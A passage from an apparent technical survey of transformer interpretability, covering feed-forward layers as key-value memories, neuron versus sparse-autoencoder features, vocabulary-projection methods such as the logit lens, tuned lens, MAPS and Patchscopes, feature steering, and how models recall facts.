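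The evidence is clearer for GPT-2 than for the Wikipedia model, where the average is near zero in both events and only the extremes differ. The 10 strongest neurons typically supply only about 5% of the total size of a layer's updates. The test leaves out the other 4,086, which could also matter.

In the last few layers, however, some strong updates do push the leading word down. The researchers traced these to small groups of values, 1.7% of the total in GPT-2 and 1.1% in the Wikipedia model. Some promote very rare words and others very common ones. They are mostly active when the input has three tokens or fewer or when the next word is obvious. The researchers suspect that those promoting rare words don't change which word the model predicts.

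### Steering a model and stopping it early

If layers work by promotion, strengthening the right values should change what a model writes. The researchers spent less than five minutes searching the projections for coherent sets of words such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", and picked 10 of GPT-2's roughly 98,000 values. They set the coefficients of these 10 values to 3, had the model continue 1,225 prompts known to provoke toxic text, and graded the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater.

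| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| 10 values picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| 10 values picked by a low toxicity score | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Lowering the probability of words the model itself links to toxic text | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Banning a list of words | 46.9% | not reported |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Strengthening the hand-picked values nearly halved the rate of toxic text but raised perplexity by 17%. The third row is a rough control. Strengthening harmless values with no common theme achieved little, so the result depends on what the chosen values promote. The method leaves the model's knowledge of toxic language in place, and Geva and colleagues warn against using it in practice without further work.

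They also used the values to save computation. In the Wikipedia model, the final answer often becomes the top candidate many layers before the end. The researchers grouped similar values into clusters and recorded which clusters were most active in layers where the final answer was already on top and in layers where it was not. On a new sentence, the model stops once its active clusters look more like those from layers where the answer was already on top. This saved 20% of the layers on average (3.2 of 16) and gave the full model's answer 94.1% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states saved 18.8% at 94.4% accuracy, so the main advantage of the clusters is that they don't require training classifiers. The method would probably save less in GPT-2, where 34% of predictions settle only in the last of 24 layers, compared with 15% in the last layer of the Wikipedia model.

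### Top examples and an illusion in BERT

Only one student labelled each key in the 2020 study, so it is unknown how often a second student would have found the same patterns. The study also didn't compare the keys with random directions, and a group at Google showed the following year why that comparison matters.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, fed BERT 624,712 sentences from four sources and studied the 768 neurons in its last layer whose values together represent a whole sentence. For one neuron, the sentences that activated it most strongly differed by source. Those from the question site Quora were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with historical dates, and those from novels described people taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Looking at only one source would have suggested a clear but misleading interpretation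 of the neuron. On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

Two people judged each set of 10 top sentences. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but also for 27 of 33 random directions. Both found one in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly picked sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences in almost any direction will resemble one another. A pattern in the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the model.

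These were not feed-forward keys, so the result does not carry over directly. The Wikipedia model had also learned from Wikipedia alone. The random vectors in the 2022 study address part of the objection for values, but not for keys. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next word may not be subject to the illusion, and reports that the top prompts of its neurons came from at least two collections of text.

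The top examples are also a very small sample. If between 10% and 50% of memories are active on a typical prefix, the average memory is active on at least 10 million of the corpus's roughly 100 million tokens, and the students saw only 25 of those cases.

### Neurons that mix concepts

The finding of 3.6 patterns per key hints at the most influential objection, which is that neurons in large language models seem rarely to correspond to clean features (Anthropic, 2022). The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If so, researchers need a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts before studying them.

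Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the second network, the sparse autoencoder, helps. They treated each neuron's coefficient and value as a ready-made feature and evaluated these features on a benchmark designed for sparse autoencoders. In one test, which has a perfect score of 1, a language model describes when a feature fires and then uses the description to predict whether it fires on new text.

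| Features | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Feed-forward neurons, only the 10 strongest per token | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Neurons in a network with random weights | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The autoencoders scored slightly higher on this test, and the neurons did on some others, but most of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. Random weights also score well, so the test is weaker evidence about either method than it appears.

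One annotator looked at ten top texts for each of 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the autoencoder features. "Nearly as interpretable" here means that most features of both kinds were hard to interpret. In the 2020 result, every key had a pattern, but the standard was looser, since a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes.

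Ye and colleagues then compared the neurons with the features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using more units that activate more rarely. About 66% of the transcoder's features had no close counterpart among the layer's own values. The transcoder may have split the layer's concepts into simpler ones, or it may have learned features that the layer does not have, and Ye and colleagues could not tell which. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits directly through neurons.

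### The dispute of late 2026

In October 2026 the case for neurons became much bolder. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. Counting the signs separately makes sense for newer models, in which the coefficient is the product of two terms:

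coefficient = Swish(*x* · *k*) · (*x* · *g*)

Here *g* is a second learned vector, and Swish is a smooth function that behaves much like *f*. If *x* · *g* is negative, the coefficient can be negative too, and the neuron then promotes the words at the bottom of its value's ranking.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped start an OpenAI project in 2023 that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models. He argues that much of the apparent mixing comes from a neuron expanding to detect related things. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", later also "diy", and then "do it yourself". He cautions that the 90% depends on how far into the weaker activations one looks and on what counts as a single thing.

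A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gave the claim firmer support with a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish a passage on which the neuron fires from a random passage 95% of the time. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

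Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect when they fire strongly. If so, looking only at top examples loses little by ignoring weak firings. But the strong range begins around the top 3% of activations, which is 3 million cases in a corpus of 100 million tokens, so 25 top examples would still be a small sample of it.

The sparsity result also comes from one model. A pseudonymous post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models needed when allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold, so a complete account of one prediction gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe. Another post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty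 of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that outsiders cannot know whether the techniques work on companies' unpublished designs.

Anthropic's work had helped turn the field away from neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme there, approached the dispute from the value side, examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs, which mix computer security with the Bible, had missed this single effect on its output.

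By this standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The standard is lenient, because a neuron that adds different concepts on different occasions can still pass. It is useful for understanding how a neuron affected a particular answer, but less useful for predicting when the neuron will fire.

Shone and Dunlap also tested the assumption that Geva and colleagues had called naive. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They read the outputs with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). According to Elie's *J-space, open models*, the J-lens measures how a small change at one layer changes the last layer on average, then multiplies by the output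 word matrix. It therefore accounts for what later layers do to a vector, which the 2020 projection ignored. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts were spread over many neurons, though most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same two researchers picked neurons by what makes them fire and what they add, without any training, and found that the neurons' output vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

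## Translating weights and activations into words

The projection that Geva and colleagues applied to value vectors works on any vector with as many numbers as an internal state, and researchers call it vocabulary projection. For a vector *x* and an output word matrix *E*,

scores = LayerNorm(*x*) · *E*

LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step, and some researchers skip it when they project weights. When *x* is an internal state, the method is called the logit lens, which dates from a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. Suppose the state at "gate" in "The dogs near the gate" gives "are" the highest score after layer 8. The model would then predict "are" if its last four layers added nothing.

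Unlike a probe, vocabulary projection needs no labelled examples and no training. The matrix is already part of the model, so there is no extra classifier that could memorise words, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a property in advance. But the results come only as words, and the method assumes that every layer represents words the same way the last one does.

### Weights as word-by-word tables

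Value vectors enter the residual stream, so it makes sense to project them as if they were states. Many other weights, such as key vectors, only ever appear in products with states. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to these weights with a short piece of algebra. They take a second matrix *E′* for which *E* · *E′* = *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. They can then insert *E* · *E′* into any product without changing its value:

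*x* · *k* = *x* · *E* · *E′* · *k* = (*x* · *E*) · (*E′* · *k*)

The first bracket is the state's projection onto the vocabulary. The second is a list with one number per word, which shows what the key responds to.

In a toy example with invented values, each state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three words, "cat" (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1) and "pet" (1, 1). For the state *x* = (2, 1) and the key *k* = (1, 1), the dot product is 3. The state's word scores are (2, 1, 3), and one suitable *E′* turns the key into (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), so the key responds most to "pet". The dot product of these two lists is 2/3 + 1/3 + 2, which is also 3.

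The same step translates both sides of the matrix *M* that an attention head applies to the states it reads:

*x* · *M* · *E* = (*x* · *E*) · (*E′* · *M* · *E*)

For GPT-2, *E′* · *M* · *E* is a table with 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns, or about 2.5 billion entries. Each row represents a word in the state that the head reads, and each column a word that the head promotes. The weights that determine where a head attends become a similar table of how strongly each word attends to each other word. The derivation ignores rescaling steps and constant terms.

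In practice Dar and colleagues use the transpose of *E* instead of an exact inverse. With the pseudo-inverse, the standard choice, the top words in each list carry little of the total, and nobody can read all 50,257 entries. To test the two methods, they projected random pairs of vectors, kept only the 1,000 largest entries of each list and compared the resulting products with the true ones. The similarity was 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse and 0.83 with the transpose.

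With the transpose, *E*ᵀ · *k* lists the key's dot product with each word's vector, so it shows which words would activate the key. In the toy case it gives (1, 1, 2), the same ranking as before, though the product is now 9 instead of 3. In GPT-2 medium, the transpose did better for short lists and the pseudo-inverse for very long ones. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse was erratic but better at most lengths.

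The tables for some heads in GPT-2 medium are easy to interpret. The highest-scoring pairs for head 7 in layer 21 include "McC" with "McCain" and "Marsh" with "Marshall", so the head seems to complete names. Head 9 in layer 20 pairs "On" with "behalf" and "Under" with "regime". Dar and colleagues picked these heads by hand from 384, so the examples don't show how many heads are this easy to interpret.

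They also trained the top three layers of a smaller GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the change in its weights onto the vocabulary. Words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence" often ranked highest. This worked for the feed-forward keys and for three of the four attention matrices. It did not work for the value vectors or the attention output matrix, which write to the residual stream. This is odd because the case for projection is strongest for those weights.

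### Two models with the same vocabulary

Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights end up with their weights arranged differently, so comparing the raw weights is not very informative. If weights can be expressed in words, the networks can be compared through their shared vocabulary. Dar and colleagues tested this on pairs of BERT models from a set of 25 that differed only in their random seeds. They projected both models' weights onto the vocabulary, correlated the results and averaged the absolute correlations for every pair of layers. An algorithm then matched the two models' layers one to one to maximize the total correlation.

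For all five groups of weights tested, most layers matched the layer with the same number. Without the projection, the matches looked random. This is the strongest result in the paper, because nothing in the procedure makes layers with the same number more likely to match.

The second test, "stitching", joined two models of different sizes. The researchers took internal states from GPT-2 medium as it read film reviews and converted them with

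*h_B* = *h_A* · *E_A* · *E_B*⁺

where *E_A* and *E_B* are the two models' word matrices and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which is suitable here because nobody has to read the intermediate list. They fed the result into the three layers of the smaller GPT-2 that they had trained on reviews. Nothing in the conversion itself involved training. In 3 of 11 runs with different random seeds, which the paper rounds to 30%, the combined model classified about 70% of reviews correctly when the states came from upper layers. Guessing gives 50%, and the other eight runs did not clearly beat it. The vocabulary can therefore serve as a bridge between models, but not a dependable one.

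### Attention heads: MAPS

Hand-picking heads does not scale to models with thousands of them. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) automated the search with a method called MAPS. They start from the same kind of word-by-word table and a list of word pairs that express a relation, such as France and Paris for "country to capital". A head's score is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the top entries in the first word's row. For example, if the capital is among the top 10 words for 30 of 40 countries, the score is 0.75. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing the relation if it scores at least 0.15, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with random heads.

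They scored every head in six models on 20 relations. To test whether the scores match what heads do on real text, they gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output promoted "London". In Llama 3.1 8B, the two measures correlated at 0.7 or above for most relations, but only at about 0.45 for the relations linking products to companies and works to locations.

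They then switched off up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for each relation. In Pythia 12B, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | All heads active | Task's heads off | Random heads off | Other tasks, all heads active | Other tasks, same heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 63% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91% | 74% |
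| Copying a word | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% | 88% |

The heads for capitals are specific to their task, while those for comparatives also matter for other tasks, which fits the finding that many heads implement several relations. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models. MAPS also recovered the heads that earlier circuit studies had found for copying names and recalling capitals. In GPT-2 small, it found 25 similar heads that those studies had not reported, so a circuit for one prompt format can leave out heads that do the same job elsewhere.

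### Following one prediction: VISIT

MAPS scores a head without running the model. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) instead follows a single run of GPT-2 and draws it as a graph. Each node is a state or a small group of neurons, labelled with the top word of its projection, and the graph keeps only the strongest connections. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one attention layer raised the projected probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. The layer's two largest heads projected to "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and to "cities".

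Katz and Belinkov also found that a head's output becomes readable only after the model multiplies it by the attention layer's output matrix, which converts it to the form that the residual stream uses. After that step, its top words overlap more with those of the final prediction in deeper layers. The rescaling step before each attention layer also affected meaning, lowering the projected probability of words like "the" and raising that of words like "Microsoft". Katz and Belinkov did not intervene on the model, and they assumed that strongly active neurons matter most. The graph can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it would require the patching experiments described earlier.

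### Training signals: Backward Lens

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, projected gradients, the signals that training uses to change weights. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the gradient of a weight matrix *W* is

gradient of *W* = Σ *x_i*ᵀ · *δ_i*, summed over the *n* tokens

where *x_i* is the matrix's input at token *i* and *δ_i* is the error signal that arrives from the later layers. A prompt of ten tokens therefore needs only ten pairs of vectors to describe a gradient with thousands of rows.

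At the top of the model, the error signal is itself made of word vectors. If *p_k* is the probability the model gives to word *k*, and *e_k* is that word's vector, the signal is

Σ *p_k* · *e_k* − *e_target*

Training subtracts the gradient, so it adds the target word's vector. Because of the residual stream, this signal also reaches the lower layers. When the researchers trained GPT-2 small to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the projected signal was "Paris" across most layers, with related words such as "Macron" elsewhere. (They read the lowest-ranked word instead of the highest because of the minus sign.)

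If a feed-forward layer is viewed as a key-value memory, a training step adds copies of the current input to the keys, or subtracts them, and moves the values towards the new answer. Katz and colleagues call this "imprint and shift". They used it to change an answer without computing a gradient, by adding a multiple of *x*ᵀ · *e_target* to one layer's value matrix. On 1,000 test facts, this matched leading editing methods on the exact prompt but generalised to paraphrases less well than the best of them. The result supports their account of how values change, but they don't recommend the method for editing.

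### Patchscopes

A list of words describes a complicated state poorly. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), by a group from Google and Tel Aviv University that included Geva, has the model write the description instead. The researchers run the model on a source sentence, save one internal state, and insert it at a placeholder in a different prompt. To find out which word a state represents, they use a prompt with several examples of a word repeated after an arrow, and the model continues the pattern. To extract a fact, they can use the prompt "The largest city in x", with the saved state in place of "x". The logit lens is the special case in which they insert the state at the last layer, so only the output step remains.

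For "Diana, Princess of Wales", they inserted the state at the last token, "Wales", into a prompt that calls for a description. The descriptions from Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, changed with the layer:

| Layer of the saved state | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
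| 5 | The title of the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

The model processes more of the name with each layer, but this happens so early that the logit lens mostly fails to show it. In all four models tested, the word-repetition prompt predicted the model's next word better than the logit lens from layer 10 upwards, but no better in the first ten layers.

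The researchers also compared Patchscopes with linear probes on 12 tasks, such as naming a company's chief executive. Patchscopes did significantly better on six and clearly worse on one. The comparison is uneven, however, because half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training the probes. A Patchscopes answer also counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens for at least one choice of the layer where they inserted the state.

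The layers after the insertion can also add knowledge. If a state identifies only "France", the model can still write "Paris", so a correct answer doesn't show that the state contained the capital. Researchers have raised the same objection to powerful probes, and here the language model acts as the probe. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of the later layers.

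### What triggers a feature and what it promotes

Projection also helps researchers label the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder first turns an internal state *h* into a longer list of activations *a*, then tries to rebuild the state from that list:

*a* = σ(*W_enc* · *h* + *b_enc*)

*ĥ* = *W_dec* · *a* + *b_dec*

Here σ sets weak or negative values to zero, and training adjusts the weights so that *ĥ* stays close to *h* while only a few activations are above zero. Each position in *a* is a feature. The matching column of *W_dec* is the vector that the feature contributes to the state, and it has the right number of dimensions for vocabulary projection.

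Researchers usually name a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate it most and asking for a description. This captures what activates the feature but not how the feature affects the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that activates on sentences about business and financial competition and promotes the concept of war. Only the two facts together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

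The Tel Aviv group compared descriptions based on activating texts with descriptions based on the feature's effect on the output. For the second kind, they either projected the feature's vector onto the vocabulary or amplified the feature and recorded which words became more likely. They tested each description in two ways:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first group activated the feature more on average.
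- For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same for two random features. The description passed if another language model could match it to the right set of texts, which guessing would achieve a third of the time.

Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, while output-based descriptions generally did better on the output test. For features from Gemma 2's residual stream, 49.2% of descriptions from activating texts passed the output test, compared with 56.5% of those from vocabulary projection and about 66% of those that combined all the evidence. Vocabulary projection takes a single matrix multiplication, while finding activating texts requires running the model over a large collection of texts.

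The researchers also read the descriptions of 100 features that had passed both tests. The two kinds of description were similar for 41% of the features, complementary for 23%, and unrelated for 13%. For the remaining 23%, the projection gave a more general concept.

Output-based descriptions can also help with "dead" features, which never fire on the reference texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the projected words to write new prompts, which activated 62% of a sample of dead residual-stream features but only 9% of those from feed-forward layers. In 73% of successful cases, one word after the start-of-text marker was enough. Such prompts rarely occur in practice, so the result doesn't show that these features play a role in normal text.

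### Choosing features for steering

The difference matters most for steering, in which researchers amplify a feature to push the model's text towards a concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores, both based on the top 20 words of its projection. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear among those 20 words. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the best-placed of the 20 words. With rank *r*, probability *p* and a vocabulary of |*V*| entries,

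output score = change in (1 − *r* / |*V*|) · *p*

For a word near the top of the ranking, the term in brackets is almost 1, so the score is roughly the gain in that word's probability.

In Gemma 2 2B, a layer 8 feature that activates on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. When the Technion researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" as if it had just read "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

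The pattern held across the 2,600 features sampled from this model and 4,200 from a larger one. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and features in the last third tended to have high output scores. Features in between scored low on both. A few features scored high on both, but they often promoted words merely associated with the concept, such as "lenses" for a "contact" feature.

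Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores. In their own test, the average number of a feature's top 20 words in each generated text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding features at random had no such effect. That test partly repeats the selection rule, because both count the same 20 words. AxBench, an existing benchmark for steering, is more independent. It combines ratings for whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

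| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (further training on examples of the concept) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The "2–3x" improvement in the abstract compares the third row with the first. Compared with the researchers' own rerun, selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest the rerun scored higher than AxBench's result because it used different instructions or because the automatic rating is unstable. The average with selection also leaves out concepts whose feature failed the test. Selection helps, but asking the model for the concept still works about twice as well.

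*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering works better when closely related features are included along with those that correlate best with the desired behaviour, since an autoencoder can split one concept into several features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that deeper layers need stronger steering. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of features at layer 20 did not respond within the tested range of strengths, compared with 46% at layer 36. The late layers, where output scores are highest, are therefore not necessarily the easiest to steer.

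### Where the translation fails

All these methods are least reliable in early layers. The logit lens treats the later layers as if they added nothing, but those layers may add a similar vector to every state, and the output word matrix relies on that vector. How information is represented also changes gradually from layer to layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the lens's average word probabilities differ from the model's final ones. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top word at more than half the layers was often the input word.

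Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the state through a learned matrix *A* and adds a learned vector *b*, with separate values for each layer:

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(*A* · *h* + *b*)

Training fits *A* and *b* so that the result matches the model's final prediction. The tuned lens was more accurate than the logit lens in every model family tested, but it reintroduces a trained component. Because that component is trained to match the model's output instead of human labels, it has less opportunity to learn a task that the model hasn't learned.

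The two lenses can lead to opposite conclusions. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the tuned lens shows early layers favouring very common words, while the logit lens mostly shows words outside the 1,000 most frequent. The paper's checks support the tuned lens. Katz and Belinkov kept the logit lens because they wanted to see the model's intermediate guesses, and because the tuned lens's learned matrices apply only to states between layers, not to single heads or neurons. Weights may also be easier to read than states. Arad and colleagues found coherent sets of words for features in the first two layers, though those words describe what the feature detects, not what it makes the model write.

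Even in late layers, readers look at perhaps the top 20 or 50 words of a projection out of tens of thousands, and every vector has top words, including a random one. Many entries are fragments. One GPT-2 head pairs "R" with "senal" and "N" with "farious", and a reader has to work out that these come from "arsenal" and "nefarious". Measures that count shared top words, as VISIT's does, treat two synonyms as a complete mismatch.

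Some functions don't correspond to any word. Elhelo and Geva expect their method to miss idioms and anything that depends on a token's position, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues report the same limit for their descriptions. Elhelo and Geva also had GPT-4o look for patterns in the tables of 2,224 heads from two models. It described a pattern for 62% of the heads overall, but for as few as 20% in some early layers. The remaining heads may have no clear function, or one that pairs of words cannot express.

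## How a model retrieves a fact

Vocabulary projection suggests that both feed-forward layers and attention heads store facts, such as the pairing of France with Paris, but it doesn't show how a model gets from a particular prompt to the right fact. Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced this process layer by layer in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Three of the four worked at Google DeepMind, and Globerson worked at Tel Aviv University and Google Research.

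One example prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". The model predicts the next word from its internal state at the last token, "by". That word has nothing to do with music or companies, so attention must bring the information there from the earlier tokens.

The researchers studied the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28. Their prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements. They used a sample of 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly.

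### Attention knockout

An attention head converts its scores into weights. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the score that token *i* gives token *j*, the weight is

*w*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*i*, *k*)), summed over the tokens *k* up to and including *i*

Attention knockout stops token *i* from attending to token *j* in chosen layers. It sets the attention score for that pair to minus infinity in every head of those layers, which makes the weight zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at "by" gives "Music" a score of 2 and gives "owned" and "by" a score of 1 each. The weights are then 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Blocking "Music" changes them to 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

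Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the rest of the prompt, which states the relation. They did this in 9 neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%, which would take a probability of 0.5 down to 0.2. Blocking the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last token before the subject does. The order was the same when the subject came later in the sentence.

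Part of the drop is unrelated to facts. GPT models rely heavily on reading the first token of a text, whatever it is, and in many prompts that token belongs to the subject. When the researchers left the first token readable, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%, down from 60%. The peaks for the subject and the relation were still at different layers.

A more basic weakness is that information can leak between tokens before the blocked layers. If the researcher blocks attention from "by" to "Music" in layers 25 to 33, information from "Music" may already have reached "owned" in layer 10, and "by" can still get it from there. A small drop therefore doesn't show that the model can do without the subject. Blocking several layers at once reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Geva and colleagues argue that a connection is critical if removing it damages the prediction,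 even if some information leaks past it. This is right, but the method is therefore better at finding important connections than at ruling others out.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, used activation patching to check the order in four newer models without blocking anything. He replaced the last token's state in a prompt about the capital of France with the state from a prompt about the language of Japan. In middle layers, the model usually answered "French", so the patch had transferred the relation but not the country. In late layers, the answer was "Japanese". By his measure, the relation began to determine the output 10 to 16 layers before the subject did. Patching the country's own token changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases from the early layers on, so the country was available there much earlier.

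### From the subject to the answer

Geva and colleagues explain recall in three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add information about Beats Music to the state at the subject's last token, "Music". They call this enrichment.
2. Attention carries the relation, here ownership, to "by".
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at "by" use the relation to extract "Apple" from the state at "Music".

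To study enrichment, they projected the state at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. It rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2's layer 40 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The rate overcounts attributes, because each subject's Wikipedia list has over 1,000 tokens, many of which are not really attributes. But such a list covers only about 2% of the vocabulary, so chance can't explain a rate near 50%.

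They then used sublayer knockout, which sets the output of attention or feed-forward layers to zero at the subject's last token, for ten layers in a row. In GPT-2, switching off the early feed-forward layers lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%. This agrees with the idea that feed-forward layers store facts, but the facts seem to be spread over many early layers.

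To study extraction, the researchers projected what each attention layer adds at the last token onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction event when the top word was the model's final answer. This happened in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts and 76.7% of the GPT-J prompts, compared with 31.3% and 41% for feed-forward layers. The answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000, so the attention layers were not simply copying the most prominent word there.

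Blocking the last token from attending to the subject reduced GPT-2's rate of extraction events from 68.2% to 30.2%. Replacing the subject's state with one from an early layer, before enrichment had finished, also lowered the rate, by up to 50%. Both results support the claim that attention draws the answer from the subject's enriched state.

The attention heads may also store facts themselves. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events, the researchers found a head whose weights paired one of the subject's tokens with the answer. One head in layer 37, for example, pairs "iPod" with "Apple". The method may miss some pairings because it uses the word-by-word tables of Dar and colleagues, which represent the subject as a plain word vector instead of an enriched state.

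### Enrichment in other models

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the canonical picture of recall. That picture came from two GPT models, however. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues tested it on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts for each model.

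Choe and colleagues repeated the sublayer knockout, switching off five layers at a time, and counted a predicted word as related to the subject if it was close in meaning to a word on the Wikipedia list. In most GPT and Llama models, the rate of related words fell sharply when they switched off early feed-forward layers. In most Qwen models, and in some DeepSeek models built on Qwen, switching off early attention layers also caused a sharp fall. They conclude that Qwen models store much of their factual knowledge in early attention layers.

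Another of their tests disagrees. They added noise to the subject, restored the clean state at one layer, and measured how much of the recovered probability they lost by cutting out attention or the feed-forward layer:

| Model | Loss without attention | Loss without the feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
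| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

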